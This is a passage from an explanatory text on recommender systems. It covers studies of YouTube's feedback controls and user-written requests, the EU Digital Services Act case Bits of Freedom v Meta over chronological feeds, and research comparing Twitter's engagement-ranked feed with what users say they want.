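Elena Hernandez, a YouTube spokeswoman, told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, she also objected that Mozilla's definition of similar videos did not account for this limit, and that Mozilla's volunteers were not representative of YouTube's users. She said YouTube's own surveys showed that viewers were generally satisfied with their recommendations.

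The point about similarity has some merit. In one of Mozilla's examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip in which the host Tucker Carlson criticised Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a clip of Carlson discussing transgender people. The second recommendation was a clear failure if the participant disliked Carlson, but not if they were just tired of Canadian politics. Mozilla concedes that one click may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what people watch afterwards may justify similar recommendations.

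The objection that the sample was unrepresentative is weaker. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so the differences between them are good evidence of what the buttons did for these volunteers. The buttons might work differently for people who would never install such an extension, but Hernandez gave no evidence that they do.

Her argument about echo chambers amounts to a case for refusing viewers' requests for their own good. That may be reasonable for political opinions, but it is much less convincing for cryptocurrency, which one participant kept seeing after asking not to.

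### Forty clicks on a simulated account

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested the same controls with simulated users in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each of their 139 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, atheist criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. Each account then repeated a single action, such as pressing "Not interested" on a recommended video about the topic, up to 40 times. At each stage, they recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video.

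Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. The table shows how much of this each control removed, averaged across the four topics, next to Mozilla's results.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic on the homepage (simulated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
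| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |

The 45% figure is for disliking videos the account had already watched. Disliking recommended videos removed only 30%. On accounts that only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share rose by 32%, though the increase was not statistically significant.

Each of these averages comes from few recommendations, because only five accounts tried each action on each topic. On the atheist accounts, for example, "Not interested" reduced the topic from 21 of 50 recommendations to 1. An effect that large is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 88% and 77% could be.

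"Don't recommend channel" removed almost all recommendations from the channels it was used on, but other channels on the same topic remained. "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels that the account had never rejected. When used often enough, it nearly worked as a topic filter, although YouTube said its controls were not topic filters.

None of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The researchers always collected these recommendations while playing the same video about the unwanted topic, and YouTube bases them mainly on what is playing. A viewer who keeps opening videos about a topic will therefore probably see more of them in the sidebar, whichever buttons she has pressed.

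### Why the two studies disagree

The simulated accounts had watched little besides the 40 videos, while Mozilla's volunteers may have been using YouTube for years. The volunteers who rejected anything rejected only about five videos each, which could be on different subjects. If, to simplify, each click cancelled the effect of one watched video, 40 clicks would cancel nearly everything a simulated account had watched, but five would barely change the recommendations of someone who had watched 400 videos on the topic.

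The simulated accounts also stopped watching videos about the topic when they started rejecting it. A real person might reject one video about guns and later watch another, which could lead YouTube to recommend more. Mozilla followed people for months, but the simulated accounts ran for less than six hours on average, so the simulation's results don't show whether the effect of the clicks would have lasted.

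The studies also measured different things. Mozilla compared individual videos, while Liu, Wu and Resnick counted any video from a channel on the topic. The 88% applies only to the homepage, while Mozilla's overall results include the sidebar, where its volunteers' feedback had slightly less effect.

The number of clicks could also explain why the buttons ranked differently. One click on "Don't recommend channel" clearly covers everything the channel makes, while one click on "Not interested" could refer to the video's subject, presenter or title. After 40 "Not interested" clicks on videos that share only a topic, it is much clearer that the viewer objects to the topic. A viewer who wanted less of a topic in 2022 would therefore probably have done best to press "Not interested" repeatedly, delete old videos on the topic from her history and stop watching new ones.

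These results are good evidence about YouTube in 2022, but not about how YouTube, TikTok or Instagram responds to feedback buttons in 2026. YouTube has had four years to change its system since the researchers collected their data, and neither study tested the similar buttons on the other two services.

### Adding a request to the score

With all four controls, viewers have to see something unwanted before they can reject it, and they can't explain why they rejected it. Netflix's tuning button also works on only one title at a time. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting users write what they want in ordinary language, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine".

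Most large recommenders score an item by predicting several responses, such as a like or a comment, then multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding the results. CTRL-Rec adds one more term:

score = usual score + w × v

Here v is an estimate of how well the item satisfies the user's request, and w is the weight given to the request.

Suppose Nora's viewing history gives a thriller a usual score of 0.8 and a history documentary 0.5. She writes that she wants to learn something this week, so v is 0.1 for the thriller and 0.9 for the documentary. If w is 0.2, the thriller still ranks higher, at 0.82 to 0.68. If w is 0.5, the documentary ranks higher, at 0.95 to 0.85. Whoever sets w decides how much the request matters, and a company could offer the text box while setting w so low that requests had almost no effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms could easily let users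 set the balance themselves.

Calculating v quickly is the difficult part. A large language model could judge how well each film fits Nora's request, but for a catalogue of 87,000 films it would have to make 87,000 judgements every time she wrote a new request. A social network might have billions of posts to judge.

Carroll and colleagues avoid this through distillation, training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. They had one language model invent requests from imaginary users and another score how well various films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They used these to train two models, one that turns a request into a vector and one that turns a film into a vector. As in matrix factorisation, the score comes from the dot product of the two vectors, which approximates the score the large model would have given.

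The system can calculate the film vectors in advance, so when Nora writes a request, it only has to calculate one new vector and compare it with the stored ones. This is fast enough to search the whole catalogue. Slower methods can only reorder a short list that the recommender has already chosen, which won't help Nora if the list contains no documentaries.

The request "Movies with inclement weather" returned *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*. "Movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, which has no ogre.

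### Nineteen film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate and review films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and another eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
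|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for effort. Written requests also cut the share of recommended films that people had already seen from 15% to 5%. One participant began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she didn't want "to just be given exactly what I want".

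People marked 16% of the recommendations as interesting with written requests and 14% without, a difference that was not significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest reduction. Clicking "Interested" in a study also isn't the same as watching a film.

The participants were probably keener on films than most people, and they knew which version had the new feature. The films were mostly well known, so the language models' training data probably included information about them, and the models might do worse with newly uploaded videos. The system also can't handle requests about the list as a whole, such as making half of it comedies.

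The test provides little evidence about how best to balance requests against past behaviour, because the researchers gave the request almost all the weight (w = 0.995). They combined each film's position in two rankings, one based on the request and one on the user's ratings. With that weight, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the ratings ranking. Past ratings can still matter in a catalogue of 87,000 films, but the participants were mostly testing a system that did what they asked.

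### Sliders for political news

Users given control over their recommendations may make them more one-sided. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) studied this with an experimental news recommender and 102 American participants recruited in late 2021.

Everyone voted 30 articles up or down. Half of them also had two sliders for each of 11 topics, such as taxes and immigration. One slider set how much news they saw about the topic, and the other set the political stance of that news, from very liberal to very conservative. The sliders also showed what the system had inferred from their votes, so a user could discover that it was giving her only liberal articles about abortion.

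The researchers scored each article from 0 for neutral to 2 for extreme. Among people who started with moderately or very extreme recommendations, those with sliders reduced their average score by about 0.4 points, while those without sliders changed theirs little. Among people who started with the least extreme recommendations, the average rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. People seemed to steer towards a level of partisanship that suited them, which was not always the centre.

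The variety of political views in the recommendations fell by about the same amount in both groups. Someone who moves her slider from very liberal to neutral gets less extreme articles, but those articles may all be neutral. People with sliders said they enjoyed the system less but felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work.

These results are tentative because none of the differences between the two groups passes the stricter statistical threshold the researchers calculated to allow for testing several measures. The system also sent people to the sliders after every five articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would look for such controls on their own.

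### How often people use controls

Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent American users. The usage figures cover people who knew about a control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings, from 1 to 5, come from people who had used the control.

| Control | Knew about it | Had used it | Effectiveness rating |
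|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |
| Remove from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |

People trusted the best-known control least, and 44% had never heard of the one that worked best on the simulated accounts. People rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which is consistent with Mozilla's results. "Don't recommend channel" may work better on ordinary accounts, or people may find it easier to notice that a channel has vanished than that a topic has become rarer.

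People rarely use feedback controls, according to research by Cunningham and others that Carroll and colleagues cite. Even Mozilla's volunteers, who had installed an extension about unwanted recommendations, gave feedback only 37 times per 1,000 videos watched when they had just YouTube's own buttons, compared with 80 times for those with the one-click button. That difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much. Among those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 23 with YouTube's own buttons and 50 with the one-click button, a clearly significant difference. Inconvenience therefore seems to be part of the reason people don't use controls.

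More recent evidence comes from small groups of volunteers. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran an experimental film recommender for 53 days with 22 people, who could switch between personalised and more varied recommendations. They changed their settings 248 times in total, about once every five days per person. Slokom and Bellogin call this active engagement, but people who volunteer to test a system built around user control are likely to try the controls.

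In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with much finer controls, such as settings to reduce the influence of their search history or make the system rely more on recent behaviour. The participants wanted more influence over their recommendations, but interviews about a mock-up can't show how many people would still be adjusting the settings a month later.

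Controls are also harder to improve when people rarely use them. A recommender receives far more data about what people watch than about what they reject, so it can learn much more from viewing. If its designers then give feedback little weight, users have less reason to provide it.

### Clicking to train the system

Many people steer recommenders through their behaviour instead. A viewer might skip a celebrity video she would enjoy because she doesn't want ten more, or play a lecture to the end so that YouTube recommends more. Some of Mozilla's participants watched videos while logged out so that the videos wouldn't affect their recommendations. Mozilla also mentions people who created new accounts.

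Changing what one watches works, but slowly. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) describes a study in which a user switched from far-right to more moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting the earlier preference after about 30 videos, or five hours at ten minutes each, while the homepage changed more gradually. For Liu, Wu and Resnick's simulated accounts, watching neutral news reduced the unwanted topic on the homepage by 38%, compared with 88% for pressing "Not interested".

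This behaviour makes the data harder to interpret, because the viewer who skips the celebrity video looks the same as someone who finds celebrities boring. Her skip is a poor guide to what she would enjoy tonight, but it may be a better guide to her considered preferences than an ordinary click would be. A system that treats every skip as a lack of interest would serve her well but be wrong about why she skipped. Collaborative filtering also uses her behaviour to predict what other people want, including people who would happily have watched the video.

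Some users try to affect other people's recommendations. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with or avoided something to influence what others saw. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them.

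Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this can succeed. Their recommender can't learn every preference, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. Suppose ten people each rate a popular book 1, two others each rate a niche book 1, and all other ratings are 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 3.16 for the popular book and 1.41 for the niche one. If the system discards patterns weaker than 1.7, it loses the niche readers' preferences and offers them the popular book.

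If four of the ten readers of the popular book also give the niche book a 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 1.82, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the two people who wanted it. The four still get the popular book, which they rated slightly higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have recommended it to them as well.

The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book-rating site Goodreads. The simulated campaign improved recommendations for readers of the chosen niche books and barely changed overall accuracy. However, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books took part in the simulation, far more than the organizers of a real campaign could expect.

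In the model, a campaign like this can also benefit the company it protests against. If the company's goal is accurate recommendations, the campaign makes them more accurate. If the company's goal is engagement, the extra ratings count towards it, even though the users who gave them exaggerated their interest.

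## The European right to a feed without profiling

YouTube decides which feedback buttons to offer and could remove any of them. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to offer one override, a version of each ranking that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. According to Stibbe's *The Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the extra duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the rest of the Act in February 2024. A Dutch court case has since tested how easy the option must be to find and how long a user's choice must last.

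### Articles 27 and 38

Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those run by very small firms. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. The explanation must include the criteria that most affect what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. The article doesn't mention numerical weights, so a platform could probably comply without revealing how much a dislike counts compared with an hour of viewing.

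If a platform offers several versions of its ranking, Article 27 also requires a "directly and easily accessible" control that lets users switch between them at any time. But it doesn't require a platform to have more than one version. Article 38 does, for very large platforms and search engines, which are those with over 45 million monthly users, according to the law firm Freshfields. They must provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. An app like Instagram has several, because it ranks its home feed, short videos (Reels) and comments separately.

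The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, particularly to analyse or predict things such as her preferences, interests, behaviour, health or location. Collaborative filtering clearly qualifies, since it uses Ana's past ratings to predict what she will like. A list of the most popular films in a country does not, because it doesn't depend on who is viewing it. A feed that shows Nora the newest posts from accounts she follows uses personal data, since it relies on her list of accounts, but it doesn't predict anything about her. The Dutch courts accepted chronological feeds as a non-profiled option.

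### Shops, social networks and Netflix

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and spreads it to the public at their request. This includes social networks, YouTube, and online shops where outside traders list their goods. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked an EU court to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least to free it from the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

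Netflix probably falls outside the Act's definition of an online platform, because it chooses its own catalogue and members can't upload films. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, wrote that a public broadcaster's video-on-demand service may not count as an online platform if it doesn't carry material from users. Adding a minor comments section would not change that. The same reasoning seems to apply to Netflix, though her answer isn't a ruling on it. Netflix members in the EU therefore probably have no right under Article 38 to a home page without profiling, although the GDPR still governs what Netflix does with their data.

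### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta has offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, argued that these feeds were too hard to find and to keep. It and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*), and it sued Meta in Amsterdam that September.

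Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a summary of its claim, describes how each app hid the option. Instagram users on Android saw only the Instagram logo, with no sign that other feeds existed. iPhone users saw a small "v" beside the words "For you". Facebook users had to go to a separate settings menu.

Users who did find the chronological feed had to keep selecting it. Both apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened them, and users also had to leave the chronological feed to reach functions such as direct messages. Comments were reset to the profiled order under every new post. If Nora opened Instagram ten times a day, she would have had to choose the chronological feed about 3,650 times a year, even if she never checked her messages.

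The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken the Act. The judges held that moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate choice to return to the profiled feed. They also held that making people repeat their choice wears them down, which breached Article 25's ban on designs that distort or impair users' ability to decide freely. Facebook's Reels had no option without profiling, and the court did not accept a search page as a substitute, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

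The court gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders for its Dutch users:

1. Keep a user's choice of feed when she moves around the app or website, and when she closes and reopens it.
2. Make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page, and in the Reels sections of both services.

Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The court refused some other requests, including those for on-screen labels such as "Profiled" and for fuller disclosure of the ranking's parameters.

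### Meta's reply and the appeals

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, because the case would no longer be urgent. It also said that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reads the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. Together they would have let Meta avoid making any changes, but defendants often make inconsistent arguments, and Meta's objection to the deadline had some merit. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until 31 December, and later accepted that the suspension implied the two-week deadline had been unrealistic. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, which was about half the shortest time it had claimed to need.

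The suspension came the day before the election. The courts considered the case inherently urgent because it was meant to stop an ongoing breach of the law, and the campaign made it more urgent. Yet Meta did not have to change anything until the campaign was over. In January, about 4% of users still had the old design, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems. Bits of Freedom had counted 9.9 million Dutch users of Facebook and 8.2 million of Instagram, so 4% would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

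Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act. It still disagrees with the finding but plans to contest it in full proceedings rather than in this fast-track case. The appeal was therefore mostly about urgency and penalties. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026) upheld both orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days and owe nothing more under this order for further delay. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

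Bits of Freedom lost on two points that matter to users. It argued that the small "v" on Instagram was too obscure, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered it a common symbol for a menu. It also complained that the chronological feed lacked useful functions, but the judges disregarded this because the group had not asked for an order about it. A platform can still make the non-profiled feed less convenient, at least until someone brings a case about it.

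After the March judgment, a Meta spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA", according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reassess the facts. In August, after months of testing, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders. The group is still in discussions about whether Meta met the deadlines. Meta released the changes in stages and often shows different designs to different users, so the testers couldn't easily tell an experiment from a bug or a breach.

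### Enforcement in the rest of the EU

The orders protect only Dutch users, but the rules behind them apply throughout the EU. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the court had interpreted the existing Act and had not created a stricter national standard. Courts elsewhere could still read the same articles differently. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi brought similar claims about YouTube to the Belgian regulator in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026).

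Meta says the European Commission and European regulators should decide the issue, not national courts. The Commission is the Act's main enforcer against very large platforms, but by July 2026 it had issued no official interpretation of how accessible or lasting the choice of feed must be. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to see how platforms redesign their feeds after a finding against them, because platforms could easily raise technical objections to any design it proposed.

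The Commission's own cases about recommenders have concentrated on addictive design. It opened formal proceedings against Meta over this in May 2024. On 10 July 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. It had reached a similar preliminary finding about TikTok that February. The Commission says Meta did not properly assess how highly personalised recommendations and other features feed the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". This mode resembles the impulsive side of the user in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The finding against Meta is not final, and the company can still contest it.

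A case about addictive design could help people who never switch feeds, because it concerns what everyone sees by default. Someone scrolling without thinking is unlikely to look for another feed.

### Three months without the ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) provides good evidence of what happens when people get a chronological feed. Working with Meta, Guess and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. They randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months during the American election of 2020, while the others kept the usual ranking.

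Participants with the chronological feed used the apps less. On Facebook, those who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the group with the usual ranking (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, a difference of about a ninth.

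The content they saw also changed, and not always for the better. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both services. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources increased by about two-thirds, from a low starting point. But the share of uncivil posts on Facebook fell by almost half, and people there saw more from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

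None of this had a significant effect on how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics, or the other main attitudes the researchers measured. Three months may be too short for attitudes to change, particularly during an election, when people hear about politics from many sources. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have made its ranking better than usual. The experiment changed the feeds of only a small number of people, so it can't show what would happen if everyone switched and publishers started writing for chronological feeds. Results may also differ on other services, and a later experiment on X's two feeds found some change in political opinions.

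### Whether the right is worth having

The drop in time spent helps to explain why a company might hide such an option. Meta earns money from advertising, so if a user spends a fifth less time on Facebook after switching, it can show her fewer adverts. The companies that profit most from a ranking therefore have the most reason to make it hard to leave, and users can rely least on their goodwill. Before the ruling, Meta could truthfully say that it offered a chronological feed, even though it discarded the user's choice every time she closed the app. Discarding her choice comes closer to acting against her interests than showing her an unwelcome ranking does, because she had already noticed the ranking and refused it.

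The law firm DLA Piper questions whether many people will use the option in *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), and adds that platforms can still nudge them towards the profiled feed. Research on feedback buttons also suggests that people seldom use controls. But in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to help it find out how often people use such options, including the switch to a feed without profiling. Past figures would also be a poor measure of demand, because Meta's users then had to hunt for the option and choose it again every time they opened the app.

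The right would still have value if few people used it. Few Netflix subscribers cancel in a given month, but all of them benefit from being able to. A company that already has a chronological feed can also offer it at modest cost, and people who prefer the profiled feed can keep it.

A second objection is that a chronological feed may be worse by the user's own standards. It favours accounts that post often, and Nora could miss her sister's engagement under forty posts from a newspaper. The experiment gives this some support, since the chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, which few people want. The drop in time spent is harder to interpret. People may have left because the feed was duller, or because they found it easier to stop once they had seen what they came for. The participants also couldn't choose their feed. Under Article 38, someone who dislikes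 the chronological feed can switch back, so the results probably overstate the harm to people who choose it.

The objection is stronger against the kind of choice the Act provides. A user may like personalised recommendations but want them to help her learn something, or to stop her scrolling at midnight. Article 38 guarantees her only one alternative, a feed without profiling, and Article 27 lets her choose only among the versions a platform already offers.

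The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, has tried to make that alternative more meaningful by advising platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge users towards profiling, and to stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while the non-profiled option is on. If platforms follow this advice, Nora could read whatever she liked in the chronological feed without training the profiled one, whereas searching to override a recommender also trains it. But the platform would still choose what the non-profiled feed maximises, and it would seem to satisfy Article 38 by showing every user the same list of the posts that keep most people scrolling.

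## Twitter's ranked timeline and what its users said they wanted

Researchers can measure the effects of a ranked feed by comparing it with a chronological one. Some of the most detailed comparisons come from Twitter, a social network for short public posts, renamed X in July 2023. Twitter has offered both kinds of feed and published its ranking formula, so researchers can unusually easily compare what the company maximises with what its users say they want.

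### How the feed scores a post

X's ranked feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. Like most large recommenders, X scores each post by adding up weighted predictions of what the user will do, such as like it, reply to it or repost it to her own followers:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance that she takes it)

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. X published a newer set in August 2026. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives the newer weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Suppose Nora follows an astronomer whose posts she loves and a politician she can't stand. The table combines those weights with made-up probabilities.

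| Action | Weight | Astronomer's comet | Politician's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 40% | 2% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 10% |
| Score | | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The politician's insult scores almost twice as high, although Nora would much rather see the astronomer's post about the comet. She rarely replies to the astronomer because she has nothing to add, but there is a one in ten chance that the insult will provoke her into an argument.

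The size of the gap depends on weights that Twitter can change at any time. Its first list in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A revised list cut this to 13.5 times, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. With the revised weight, the insult would score nearly four times as high as the comet.

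The formula also counts negative reactions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the 2026 code, puts the weight for reporting a post at −234. If there is a 0.1% chance that Nora will report the insult, its score falls to 0.29, still just above the comet's. At 0.2%, it falls to 0.05. So the formula does much more to protect a user who tends to report such posts than one who tends to argue with them.

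The formula applies the −234 weight to the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports it has received, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that rare actions get large weights partly because their low probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score.

The 2026 formula also adds 0.004 for each second the viewer will probably spend looking at a post. An expected minute adds 0.24, as much as a 48% chance of a like, whether the viewer enjoys the post or it makes them angry.

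### Ten ranked tweets against ten recent ones

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's two feeds as they were in February 2023. The researchers first released the results that May. Their 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

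A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

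The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
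| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Overall, the ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, so engagement was somewhat useful as a guide to their preferences. For political tweets, however, the ranking did worse than a feed that made no predictions. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

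Milli and colleagues surveyed readers about four emotions, and ranked tweets increased all of them: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly by whether users come back. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) independently found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

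### Ranking by what people said

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. If someone said yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to eight, the feed contained the seven plus three of the eight, picked at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side.

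The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change. When several tweets had the same score, they chose the ones without hostility instead of picking at random. The resulting feed had far less hostility than either of Twitter's feeds, without showing people more from their own side. Favouring tweets without hostility was the designers' value judgement, since the participants hadn't asked for it.

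The third feed was an exploratory test that drew on a pool of only about 20 tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the audit covered most of them at only one point in time.

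### Two selves on one account

Nora can reply to the politician and still sincerely say she would rather not have seen the post. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced earlier with the bowl of potato chips, shows how such conflicts can mislead a company that only wants to please her. In the model, p is the chance that her impulsive self moves on to the next item, and q is the chance that her reflective self is still interested after each one.

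If an item is worth v to the reflective self while it is interested, and the time it takes is worth W, then on average

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she values, and the second the part when she is only drifting. Drifting makes the session longer but reduces the benefit. The table uses the earlier example, in which v is 2 and W is 1, to compare two ways of lengthening the session.

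| | Items she values | Items she drifts through | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More gripping posts (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Posts that stay interesting (q = 0.944) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

A company that measures only session length sees the same improvement, from 11 items to 19, whether Nora is much better off or has lost nearly everything she gained from visiting.

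If the company keeps making its posts more gripping, Nora's session is longest when p is 10/11. She then scrolls through ten more items after the ten she values, and her net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the feed that maximizes engagement gives its user no net benefit.

More gripping posts may also be better ones. Suppose each item is worth 2 + p, so that its value rises with its pull. Nora's net benefit then grows from 10 when p is zero to about 14.7 when p is 0.68 and her session is about 12 items long. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.95 and the session is nearly 30 items long. A company that keeps pursuing the same measure could therefore improve its feed at first and later make it worse.

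The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. This is an assumption about welfare that data on behaviour can't test. The model is also about when to stop, while the Twitter audit is about which posts to show. But both have the same basic problem, because Nora's replies, like her extra items, can come from a self whose choices she doesn't endorse.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

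The audit's chronological feed wasn't a perfect baseline, because people often follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

In the summer of 2023, researchers working independently of X paid American users to keep to either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

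The table shows how people who switched differed from people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
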